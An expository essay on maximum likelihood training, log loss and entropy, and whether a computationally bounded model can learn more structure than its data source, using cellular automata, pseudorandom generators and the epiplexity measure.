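# Maximum likelihood as distribution matching, and whether a model can learn more structure than its data source contains

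## What does a model trained by maximum likelihood do?

Maximum likelihood is a method for fitting a probability model to data. A probability model assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and its adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine those probabilities. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the parameters to make the probability of the observed data as high as possible. Statisticians have long used the method to fit simple curves to measurements. AI companies use it on a much larger scale for pretraining, the stage in which a large language model learns to predict text.

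The source, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the data, such as a physical process, a crowd of writers or a computer program. In *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning*, Makin (2022) strictly distinguishes the source's probabilities from the model's. We observe only samples from the source, not its probabilities, whereas the model's probabilities follow from a formula that somebody chose. Learning means moving the model's probabilities towards the source's. Makin writes that this can fail because the training procedure misses the best parameters or because no parameters match the source. The second failure can happen when matching the source would take more computation than the model has, and much of the dispute about what likelihood training can teach a model is about that case.

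### Log loss and entropy

Models are usually trained using log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit for an outcome the model gave probability 1/2, two bits for 1/4, about ten bits for 1/1,000, and zero for probability 1.

Makin explains the unit with a guessing game. Someone hides a marble under one of four cups, choosing cup A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. A player who knows these odds has to find it with yes/no questions. The best plan is to ask about A first, then B, then C, so that A takes one question, B two, and C and D three, for an average of ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 questions. The number of questions for each cup equals its log loss. A player who wrongly thinks the four cups are equally likely will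 split them into pairs and need two questions every time, so the wrong model adds an average of a quarter of a bit per game.

The entropy of the hiding scheme is 1.75 bits. Entropy is the average log loss of a model whose probabilities equal the source's, and no model can average less. Makin derives this bound from a standard inequality about logarithms. Entropy is a property of the source and need not be zero. A perfect model of the marble game still loses an average of 1.75 bits a round, because the marble's location is uncertain even when its probabilities are known.

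Minimizing log loss is the same as maximizing likelihood. Suppose four rounds put the marble under A, B, A and C. The player with the right odds gave that record a probability of ½ × ¼ × ½ × ⅛ = 1/128, and the player with equal odds gave it (¼)⁴ = 1/256. Taking negative base-2 logarithms turns these products into total losses of 7 and 8 bits, so the model with the higher likelihood always has the lower loss. With enough data, a model's average loss on the record also comes close to its expected loss on new data from the same source.

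### Predicting text one token at a time

Nobody can write down a table of probabilities for every possible page of text. Language models get round this by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computing a probability for each token given the ones before it. The probability of the whole text is then the product

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

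where the bar means "given". Nothing is lost in this step, since every probability distribution over sequences factors in this way.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and its loss on the last word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". If a model gave the four words probabilities of 1/16, 1/32, 1/4 and 1/64 in turn, its total loss on the sentence would be 4 + 5 + 2 + 6 = 17 bits. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that this total is also the number of bits needed to store the sentence for a reader who has the same model, and that practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of it on long texts. A good predictor is therefore also a good compressor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, places this equivalence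 at the centre of modern AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and describes the field's many techniques as ways of harnessing what comes out of training such a model.

Developers usually quote the average loss per token, often in natural logarithms, which makes the number about 0.69 times its value in bits. Pachocki's post gave this average for OpenAI's models on a fixed body of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. If these are in natural logarithms, the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the models gave the correct next token rose from about 37 to about 47 per cent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen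 about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But nobody knows the entropy of that code, so we cannot tell from the curve how much further the loss can fall.

### Sampling and evaluating

We can think of the source as a program that takes random coin flips as input and outputs an example. For the marble game, the program is short. It flips a coin and chooses A on heads. On tails, it flips again and chooses B on heads. If the second flip is also tails, it flips a third time to choose between C and D.

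The program just described samples, meaning that it draws an example from a distribution. Evaluating is a separate task, in which a program computes the probability of a given example. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a program that can do both within a fixed time limit. It can turn a tape of random bits into an example and return the probability of any example, and the probabilities it returns must match the distribution it samples from.

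In the marble game both are trivial. They come apart once the source has hidden inputs. Someone who rolls two dice and announces only the total samples with one throw. To evaluate the probability of a 9, a listener has to work out which throws could have produced it (3 and 6, 4 and 5, 5 and 4, 6 and 3) and divide by 36. In general, for a hidden input z,

P(x) = Σ_z P(z) · P(x | z),

a sum over every hidden input that could have led to x. Sampling runs the program once. Evaluating by the direct route runs it for every possible z, and with 64 hidden bits that means about 18 quintillion runs. Sometimes a clever method avoids the sum, as it does for dice. Sometimes nobody knows one.

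Maximum likelihood training requires a model that can compute the probability of examples it did not generate, because the log loss on each training example is computed from that probability. A program that produced perfect samples but could not return probabilities would give the trainer no loss to minimise. A language model uses its next-token probabilities both to sample and to evaluate. To sample, it draws a token from them, appends it and repeats. To evaluate a given text, it multiplies the probabilities of the text's tokens. The source of the data had to produce samples but did not need to be able to compute their probabilities.

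### Program length and running time

If the source and the model are both programs, we can measure the length of each. A knitting pattern for a plain scarf fits on one line, because the knitter repeats the same row two hundred times. A scarf with a randomly chosen colour for every stitch needs a pattern that lists the colour of every stitch. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it and then stops. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. Most objects are like the random scarf. Of all the strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand have a program that is ten or more bits shorter than the string.

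Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. The instruction "try every combination" is enough to open a combination lock, and it is just as short for a lock with ten digits as for one with four, but the work grows from ten thousand attempts to ten billion. Finzi and colleagues give the example of chess. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program that searches every line of play to its end would play perfectly, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. A learner or model with limited computation is called a bounded learner, and every real one is bounded. Theorists usually set the limit at polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This limit is generous, and Finzi and colleagues suspect that much finer limits matter for neural networks.

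### Pseudorandom generators and one-way functions

A card game on a phone deals a deck that looks shuffled, but the phone computes the order from a short number called the seed. Anyone who has the seed and the program can predict every card. A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program of this kind whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. One way to build one, used by the numerical software JAX, is to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

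The strict standard is equivalent to requiring that no efficient predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Suppose a generator that meets this standard stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. All the randomness is in the seed, so the entropy of the output, which is the lowest average loss any model could reach, is at most 128 bits. A computationally bounded model trained on many such outputs, each from a fresh seed, will still have a loss close to a million bits on each one, about the same as if it guessed at random.

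One-way functions are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert. The standard candidate is multiplication of large primes. Multiplying 53 by 61 on paper is easy, but recovering the two factors from 3,233 takes some trial and error, and the gap in difficulty widens quickly as the numbers grow. More exactly, "infeasible to invert" means that every efficient algorithm, given the output for a random input, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but cryptographers believe they do and build pseudorandom generators from them.

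Finzi and colleagues point out how this affects next-token prediction. If a text lists two primes and then their product, the product adds nothing to a capable model's loss, because the model can multiply the primes. If the product comes first, the model has to factor it to predict the primes. The entropy of the whole text is the same in both orders, but if factoring is as hard as it seems, the lowest loss a computationally bounded model can reach is higher when the product comes first.

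### Elementary cellular automata

Much of the experimental work on these questions uses a very small kind of source. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step all the cells change at once, and each cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, so a rule is a table with eight entries, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. This is rule 54:

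| Left, own, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line of the table, 00110110, is 54 in binary, which gives the rule its name. Martínez, Adamatzky and McIntosh (2014), in *Complete Characterization of Structure of Rule 54*, read the table as a model of excitation. A resting cell (0) becomes excited if at least one neighbour is excited, and an excited cell (1) stays excited only if both neighbours are at rest. They also close the row of cells into a ring, so the first and last cells are neighbours.

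Two steps from a row of eight cells look like this:

```
start     0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0
step 1    0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0
step 2    1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0
```

In the starting row, the fourth cell is a 0 between two 1s, the pattern 101, so it becomes 1. The third cell is a 1 between two 0s, the pattern 010, so it stays 1. In the middle row, the third cell has 1s on both sides, the pattern 111, so it becomes 0. The first cell's left neighbour is the eighth cell, so its pattern in the middle row is 001 and it becomes 1. Together, the two steps use all eight entries of the table.

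The automaton becomes a source in the sense used above when its starting row is random. Suppose eight coin flips set the starting row, the rule is applied once, and only the result is shown. Sampling takes eight flips and eight look-ups. Evaluating a result's probability means working backwards to find every starting row that produces it. For example, 00000000 can come only from a row of all 0s or a row of all 1s, so its probability is 2/256 and its log loss under a perfect model is 7 bits. Running the rule forwards also takes more computation as the number of steps grows. One experiment by Finzi and colleagues used 48 steps on 64 cells, which takes 3,072 look-ups. The output varies greatly between rules. Rule 15 gives repeating patterns, rule 30 gives rows that look random, and rule 54 gives something in between, with small shapes that travel along the row and collide.

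In all of these cases, the source is only an eight-entry table and a few lines of code to apply it. A model that reproduced the source's probabilities exactly would have the lowest possible average loss. If the best possible model matches the source, can training produce anything the source lacks?

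## Why can no model beat the true source, and what is thought to follow?

The proof that no model can average a lower log loss than the source's own probabilities takes a few lines. Let Q(x) be the probability that the source produces the outcome x, and P(x) the probability that the model gives it. The model loses log 1/P(x) on that outcome, and its expected loss is the average of this quantity over the outcomes the source produces. Since log 1/P(x) equals log 1/Q(x) plus log Q(x)/P(x), the average splits into two sums:

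Σ Q(x) log 1/P(x) = Σ Q(x) log 1/Q(x) + Σ Q(x) log (Q(x)/P(x)).

The first sum on the right is the source's entropy, which does not depend on the model. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the source, written D(Q‖P). Training can therefore lower the expected loss only by lowering the divergence.

Gibbs' inequality is the fact that the divergence is never negative. It follows from a property of the natural logarithm: ln t is at most t − 1 for every positive t, and equals it only at t = 1. Setting t = P(x)/Q(x) and averaging over the source's outcomes gives

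−D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln (P(x)/Q(x)) ≤ Σ Q(x) (P(x)/Q(x) − 1) = Σ P(x) − Σ Q(x) ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the source's probabilities add up to 1 and the model's probabilities for the same outcomes add up to at most 1. The divergence is zero only if P(x) = Q(x) for every outcome, so the source's distribution is the single best model. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) reach the same result using Jensen's inequality, a general fact about averages of curved functions.

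A bent coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 has an entropy of 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) = 0.881 bits per toss. A model that treats the coin as fair has a log loss of 1 bit per toss, so its divergence from the coin is 0.119 bits per toss, or about 119 bits over a thousand tosses.

| Model's probability of heads | Expected loss (bits per toss) | Divergence (bits per toss) |
|---|---|---|
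| 0.7 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 1.103 | 0.222 |
| 1.0 | infinite | infinite |

The 0.9 model is right that heads is likelier, but it loses more than the fair-coin model because every tail costs it 3.32 bits.

Swapping the source and the model changes the divergence, so it is not an ordinary distance. If the coin were fair and the model gave heads 0.7, the divergence would be 0.126 bits. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, complains that many accounts of training leave the direction unspecified. Maximum likelihood uses the direction that penalises a model heavily for giving little probability to outcomes that occur, and much less for spreading some probability over outcomes that don't. Aboulalaâ connects this to language models' tendency to make things up.

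The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the divergence between the source and the model is a sum over positions. Each term is the divergence between their next-token distributions, averaged over the contexts the source produces. A model that matches the source on whole texts must therefore match its next-token probabilities in every context that occurs, and a mismatch in a common context adds more to the total than an equal mismatch in a rare one.

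### Finite data and models that cannot match the source

Gibbs' inequality holds on average, but a model can beat the source on a particular record. Suppose ten tosses of the bent coin give eight heads. Maximum likelihood sets the probability of heads to 0.8, which gives a total loss of 7.22 bits on the record, against 7.59 bits for the true probability of 0.7. On new tosses, the fitted model does worse, with an average loss of 0.922 bits a toss against 0.881 for the true probability.

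The distribution with the lowest possible loss on a training set is the empirical distribution, which gives each outcome the frequency it had in the data. For a coin, this approaches the source as the tosses accumulate. For text it is useless because, as Aboulalaâ points out, it gives probability zero to every passage not in the corpus. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and no corpus can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. A neural network can do better because it represents similar contexts in similar ways, so what it learns from one context carries over to others. By contrast, Makin describes a machine with enough parameters to memorise its training data, which would make no errors on that data but would get everything else wrong.

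The statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out a correction for this in 1973. De Leeuw (2011) describes his reasoning in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, a commentary on Akaike's paper of the same name. By this account, Akaike started from a fitted model's expected log-likelihood on new data and noted that maximising it minimises the expected divergence from the truth. The loss on the training data understates that divergence because fitting adjusts the parameters to make that loss small. Akaike's criterion compensates by adding a penalty of one unit of total loss, measured in natural logarithms, for each adjustable parameter.

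If the family of models does not include the source, more data cannot bring the loss down to the source's entropy. Suppose a source tosses a fair coin once and reports the result twice, so that it produces HH or TT with equal probability and has an entropy of 1 bit per pair. Suppose also that every model in the family treats the two reports as independent tosses of the same coin. The best model sets the probability of heads to one half, which gives each pair a probability of ¼ and a loss of 2 bits. The divergence of 1 bit remains no matter how many pairs the model is trained on.

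Classical theory assumed that the model family contains the source distribution. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what the estimate converges to when it does not, and credited Berk and Huber with independently raising the question before him. Under suitable technical conditions, the estimate converges to the member of the family with the smallest divergence from the source. De Leeuw finds the same idea in Akaike's treatment of restricted models. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing a later monograph by White, explains that one gives up on convergence to the truth and asks only for convergence to the best approximation. Aboulalaâ considers all language models misspecified in this sense, because the true distribution of a language is not among those a network can represent.

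*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimising general-purpose AI, names the errors that make a trained model fall short of the ideal. Approximation error arises when the model family does not include the source distribution, estimation error arises because the training sample is finite, and optimisation error arises when the training algorithm stops before it reaches the best parameters. Each raises the model's expected loss above the source's entropy.

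### The distribution-matching view, premise by premise

Many people draw a conclusion from Gibbs' inequality that is much broader than the inequality itself. This distribution-matching view holds that likelihood training can at best reproduce the source, so nothing a model learns goes beyond it.

1. The source's distribution has the lowest expected log loss of all models, and no other distribution ties with it.
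2. Some program produces the data. In the clearest cases the program is short, as when a cellular automaton's rule acts on a random starting row.
3. This program fixes the source's distribution completely, so the best model needs no more than this program, plus perhaps a few lines to make it return probabilities.
4. Training rewards a feature only for bringing the model closer to the best model. If a trained model contains more than the source's program, the surplus is either redundant or a mistake, and better training could do without it.
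5. Therefore no useful feature of a trained model exceeds what the source already contains.

Finzi and colleagues call this the prevailing view and set out to refute it. They say its supporters attribute any difference between model and source to too limited a family of models or too little data. Statisticians call these approximation error and estimation error, and treat both as shortfalls. Someone taught this way has no reason to look for anything valuable in the difference.

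Gibbs' inequality proves premise 1, and premise 2 is true by construction for automata and other artificial sources. Human text probably has no short generating program, because its source includes the writers and much of the world they write about. The argument still works without a short program, but its conclusion becomes that a language model learns no ability that wasn't used to produce its training text. This claim is weaker than the one about automata but more consequential.

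Finzi and colleagues describe how readily the view extends to human intelligence. On this view, if training on human data can at best copy the process that produced it, pretraining on that data should not let AI models surpass people. The log loss seems to support this. Suppose 70 per cent of the people who write about some question get it right and 30 per cent get it wrong. The model with the lowest expected loss gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.3, as with the bent coin, and a model that gave the right answer a probability of 1 would have an infinite expected loss. As Aboulalaâ observes, no term in the training objective refers to the world, so a high probability means that a statement is typical of what people write, not that it is correct.

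### Where the view appears in print

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) begins its abstract with the argument that generative models learn to imitate the distribution of their training data, and so "we may not expect the artificial model to outperform the humans". The paper then reports an exception, a chess model that sometimes plays better than every player in its data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the conditions for such exceptions.

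*Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, states the view without reservation: language models "do not originate new distributions" but recombine and interpolate within the support of what they have observed. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. Taken literally, the claim is wrong. The last step of a language model, called the softmax, turns a list of scores into probabilities that are all above zero, so every possible text is in the model's support, including texts nobody has written. The claim makes more sense as a loose statement of premise 5, that the substance of whatever a model produces was already in the human activity behind the data. As evidence, the paper cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rare parts of the distribution.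 But that loss comes from sampling errors that build up from one generation of models to the next, so the finding doesn't show what the first model, trained on the original data, had learned.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) state this view as a formal limit in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They argue that a language model cannot do a task that requires extrapolation outside the region spanned by its training examples, causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not contain, or information from after the training data ends. To test this, they compared real measurements of a short circuit, in which diodes limit the voltage, with artificial measurements generated by scripts that a language model wrote. The model was given a few basic values in one case and the full experimental procedure in the other. In the artificial data, resistance matched voltage divided by current to within about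 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is rounding error. In the real data the mismatch was about 0.006 ohms, because instruments measure voltage and current separately, each with its own noise. The data generated from the full procedure also stayed below 0.3 volts, where the circuit's interesting behaviour does not occur.

Kimuya and colleagues conclude that the limit comes from the architecture of these models and that no prompt can remove it, but one circuit is narrow evidence for that conclusion. The scripts imitated a noisy sensor poorly, which is a good reason not to accept a language model's numbers as measurements. But the experiment was not designed to compare what a model learned from data with what the source of that data contained, and the distribution-matching view is about that comparison.

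*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) relies on a more careful version. It argues that AI models' abilities converge because the models are getting closer to a fixed distribution, that of human text, and predicting that text takes only a limited number of abilities. It concedes that reinforcement learning and synthetic data may change the distribution, in which case the explanation may fail. On this account, the limit on a model's abilities depends on which training data its developer chooses.

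The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports his view that models trained on human text and images cannot yet generate new knowledge through experience, as an infant does by playing with toys, and that AI needs a source of data that is not static. His argument concerns what the data lacks and does not depend on Gibbs' inequality, so refuting the distribution-matching view would not refute it.

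### Running every seed

Premise 3 has a hidden difficulty. The source's program only generates samples, but a model must also compute the probability of a given sample. With unlimited computation this would not be a problem, because a mechanical procedure can turn any sampler into a program that computes these probabilities.

Suppose the sampler reads k random bits, called its seed, and outputs an example. To find the probability of an example x, run the sampler on each of the 2^k possible seeds, count how many runs output x, and divide the count by 2^k. A ring of three cells under rule 54 is small enough to show in full:

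| Seed (starting row) | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output after one step | 000 | 111 | 111 | 100 | 111 | 010 | 001 | 000 |

Three of the eight seeds lead to 111, so its probability is 3/8. Two lead to 000, for a probability of 1/4, and 100, 010 and 001 have 1/8 each. The other three rows never occur.

We can use the same count to predict one symbol at a time, as a language model does. Four of the eight seeds give a 1 in the first cell, so before any output is visible, the predicted probability of a 1 there is 1/2. Once that 1 appears, only those four seeds remain possible. Three of them give a 1 in the second cell, so the next probability is 3/4. After two 1s, all three remaining seeds give a 1 in the third cell, so the last probability is 1. Multiplying 1/2 by 3/4 by 1 gives 3/8 again.

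The extra instructions ("try every seed, count the matches, divide") are the same for every sampler, so they add a fixed number of bits to the program. *The Least Wrong Model Is Not in the Data* (Stiffelman, 2014) applies this reasoning to functions in general. Anyone who has a program for a function can find the input behind a given output by trying inputs until one works, so the inverse requires essentially no additional information. Finzi and colleagues express this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, which differs by at most a constant between a function and its inverse. They conclude that, without a limit on computation, there is no essential gap between sampling and computing likelihoods.

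The running time, however, grows quickly, since each additional seed bit doubles the number of runs. At a billion runs a second, computing the probability of one 64-cell row would take about 585 years, and training needs a probability for every example in the data.

The contrast is extreme for the pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed, on which a feasible model loses close to a million bits. A model with unlimited computation could keep a list of all the seeds consistent with the output so far. Each early bit would eliminate about half of them. After about 140 bits, almost certainly only one seed would be left, and the model could use it to compute the rest of the million bits without error. Its total loss would average about 128 bits. The generator's program is equally short in both cases.

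Two papers on the limits of language models describe unlimited computation in terms of information. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a toy example in which a reasoner with a limited budget can access 3 bits of knowledge at first and 5 after an inference step. With an infinite budget, the reasoner can access all 5 bits from the start, and reasoning adds nothing. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing cannot add information about an unknown mechanism, to set a fixed ceiling that more computation can only help a learner approach.

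Even with unlimited computation, the distribution-matching view holds only approximately. Some samplers, such as a program that tosses a coin until it lands heads, use no fixed number of random bits, and for these, counting over finitely many seeds may only give better and better approximations. A network that matched the source perfectly could also be far larger than the source's program. Enumeration proves that a program only slightly longer than the source's would be enough for the best possible model, but training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss and does not search for the shortest program.

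### A theorem about functions, a conclusion about programs

The gap in the argument lies between premises 1 and 3. Gibbs' inequality compares functions, meaning tables that assign a probability to each outcome. Two programs that compute the same table have the same expected loss, however much they differ in length or running time. But the argument's conclusion is about features, which are parts of programs. To infer the contents of the best program from the best table, one has to know which programs compute that table, and a time limit changes which programs can do so.

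A fast program for calculating the source's table of probabilities may exist but work differently from the sampler. Consider a source that tosses a fair coin 100 times and reports only the number of heads. Sampling takes 100 tosses and a tally. Calculating the probability of a total by running through every possible sequence of tosses would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs, about 10³⁰. But the rule that generates Pascal's triangle gives the number of ways to get each total from the numbers for one toss fewer. With this rule, about 5,000 additions give the probability of 50 heads, which is roughly 8 per cent. The sampler does not contain the rule, because it can produce a total without counting the ways to reach it. The extra method takes only a few lines in this case, but Gibbs' inequality does not limit how long it might have to be for other sources.

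For other sources, there may be no fast program that computes the table. The feasible models then do not include the source, and the best of them is the one with the smallest divergence from it. That model's program can have a very different length from the source's, because divergence does not measure program length. For example, a feasible model of a pseudorandom generator's output can do almost no better than guess every bit at even odds, and the program for that is shorter than the generator. So a time limit does not by itself make the best model richer than the source. But under a time limit the proof that it cannot be richer no longer applies, and whether it is richer depends on the source and the amount of computation available.

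## How can the structure in a learned model be measured?

To decide whether a model contains more structure than its source, we need to measure the structure in both. We can use program length for an artificial source, but file size is not a suitable measure for a trained network. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with billions of parameters trained on only a few examples. Its file is as large as a fully trained network's, yet it must have a very short description, since a seed reproduces the random starting values and training changed them little.

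Log loss does not measure structure either, because it counts only what stays unpredictable. Suppose that in two long files of 0s and 1s, every second symbol is a fair coin toss. In the first file, all the other symbols are 0. In the second, each of the other symbols comes from looking up the last ten tosses in a fixed table of 1,024 random bits. The best model has a loss of half a bit per symbol on both files, but for the first file it is a line of code, while for the second it also has to contain the table.

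### Two-part codes

A two-part code describes data in two steps. It first gives the bits of a model and then the bits needed to encode the data with that model, which equal the model's total log loss. The minimum description length principle, due to Jorma Rissanen, recommends the model that makes the sum as small as possible:

L(x) = min over models H of [ L(H) + log 1/P(x | H) ],

where L(H) is the length of the model's description. A more detailed model has to save at least as many bits on the data as its own description adds.

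For the file with the look-up table, the choice depends on the file's length. These totals leave out the few bits of ordinary code that either model needs:

| Length of file | Model that guesses every symbol | Model that contains the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 symbols | 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 bits | 1,024 + 500 = 1,524 bits |
| 10,000 symbols | 0 + 10,000 = 10,000 bits | 1,024 + 5,000 = 6,024 bits |

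In the short file, most entries of the table would never come up, so storing them wastes space. In the long file, each entry comes up about five times and saves a bit each time. Storing information about coin tosses in the model never shortens the code, so the tosses always end up in the data part.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues add a time limit to this scheme. Let T(n) be the number of steps allowed for data of n bits, and let 𝒫_T be the set of programs that can both sample and evaluate within that limit. For a random source output X, the best program is

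P* = the program in 𝒫_T that minimises |P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over what the source produces. If several programs tie, the shortest wins. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is its expected log loss:

S_T(X) = |P*|,  H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)].

For 10,000 symbols of the file with the table, S_T is about 1,024 bits plus a little code, and H_T is about 5,000 bits. H_T is an average over everything the source might have produced, so memorising one record does not lower it. X normally stands for a whole data set, so epiplexity usually grows with the data set, as it did between the two rows above. Small differences in epiplexity are not meaningful, because they can depend on the choice of programming language.

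This definition lets us state the question about the distribution-matching view precisely as whether S_T(X) can be much larger than the length of the program that produced X.

The answer depends on both the requirement to evaluate probabilities and the length penalty. If a model only had to sample, the source's own program would qualify whenever it was fast enough, and a longer program would never be needed.

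The length penalty rules out a different trivial answer. If we asked only for the lowest loss within the time limit, a model for a row of 64 cells could be a table listing the probabilities of all 2⁶⁴ rows, because a computer that can jump to any memory address would find an entry almost at once. The table would match the source exactly, but its size would reflect only the number of possible rows. (A Turing machine moves along its tape one step at a time, so the time limit would cap the table at the length the machine could read, which still allows models much longer than the data.) With the penalty, such a table has a higher total than the uniform model, a tiny program that gives every n-bit string the probability 2⁻ⁿ and so has a total of n bits plus a constant. P* can therefore never be much longer than the data.

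The sum S_T + H_T is at least the source's ordinary entropy and, because of the uniform model, at most n plus a constant. Allowing more time can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged, but it can shift bits from either part to the other. More time usually raises S_T and lowers H_T, because richer models can then run within the limit.

Finzi and colleagues also define a conditional version, S_T(Y | X), for models that receive X and predict only Y. An image classifier, for example, predicts labels and doesn't need to model the images. Their cellular automaton experiments use this version, with the starting row as X and the later row as Y.

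### Repeating strings, noise and pseudorandom output

Three simple sources of n-bit strings show how the definition separates structure from randomness. The first outputs 0101… or 1010… with equal probability. The second tosses a fair coin n times. The third runs a pseudorandom generator with a k-bit seed.

| Source | Ordinary entropy | H_T | S_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating string | 1 bit | constant | constant |
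| Coin tosses | n bits | n bits, up to a constant | constant |
| Pseudorandom generator | at most k bits | almost n bits | almost constant |

The repeating string is easy to describe and predict. Coin tosses are impossible to predict, but the uniform model matches their distribution exactly, so a longer model cannot improve on it.

The last row is a theorem. Finzi and colleagues assume a generator G that stretches k random bits into n bits, where n is at most some fixed power of k. They also assume that no polynomial-time test can tell its output from coin tosses with an advantage of more than ε, even a test supplied with extra information chosen for each input length. For polynomial time limits,

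n − 2 − nε < H(G) ≤ n + c  and  S(G) ≤ c + nε,

with c a constant. For a secure generator, ε shrinks faster than the inverse of any power of k, so nε soon becomes negligible.

The proof turns a good model into a test that distinguishes the generator's output from truly random strings. A string is favoured at level t if the model gives it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t), which saves at least t bits compared with guessing. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can be favoured at level t, and a truly random string is one of them with a probability of at most 2^−t. Checking whether a string is favoured takes only one run of the model, so the test is efficient, and the generator's output can therefore pass it with a probability of at most 2^−t + ε. Summing these probabilities over levels 1 to n shows that the average saving is less than 2 + nε bits. The sum of the two parts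 cannot exceed n plus a constant, so the limit on S follows by subtraction.

A bounded learner finds less structure in this source than it contains, because the learner's best model includes none of the generator's mechanism.

Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026) proves a related result that does not involve program length. Fortnow treats a trained network as an efficiently computable distribution, with its weights as extra information for each input length, and assumes that the model gives every string at least some exponentially small probability, as the softmax does. If such a model's average loss on the generator's output is no higher than the loss from guessing, then its divergence from the uniform distribution is negligible. Without the assumption about minimum probabilities, a few very unlikely strings can make the divergence large, but the total difference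 between the model's probabilities and the uniform ones is still negligible.

The model's excess code length on a string x is log 1/μ(x) − n, where μ(x) is the model's probability for x and n is the number of bits used under uniform guessing. Averaged over the generator's output, this excess is zero or less, by assumption. Averaged over coin tosses, it equals the model's divergence from the uniform distribution. Any efficiently computable quantity that stays within polynomial bounds must have nearly the same average in both cases, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. So the divergence, which cannot be negative, must be close to zero.

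For the generator with a 128-bit seed and a million output bits, the divergence of the uniform distribution from the true one is about 999,872 bits, yet even a perfect optimiser would bring a feasible model only to the uniform distribution or something close to it. Fortnow's theorem does not establish whether the program computing that distribution is short, since a huge network can also produce uniformly random bits. Epiplexity rules out such a network by penalising program length.

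### A source with high epiplexity

All three of these sources have almost constant epiplexity. The file with the look-up table has more, but showing that no shorter program could do nearly as well takes care. Finzi and colleagues prove that there is a sequence of sources over n-bit strings whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n, again with a polynomial time limit. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist that are secure even against attackers with extra information for each input length.

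Their source is like the file with the table, but has a secret key instead of the table. The key K has m bits and selects one function F_K from a pseudorandom family, so nobody without the key can efficiently tell F_K from a random function. The source draws m random bits x and outputs x followed by F_K(x), which is about four times as long as x. A model that contains the key needs m bits plus a constant for its program. It then needs m bits for x and none for F_K(x), so its total is 2m plus a constant.

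There are only about 2m programs of at most log m bits. If one of them came close to predicting F_K(x) for more than a negligible fraction of keys, it could be used to efficiently tell the family from random functions. Together, these programs can therefore come close to predicting F_K(x) for only a small fraction of keys, so for at least one key, every such program has a total above 2m plus the constant. The best model for that key must be longer than log m bits. Since n is about 5m, log m grows at the same rate as log n.

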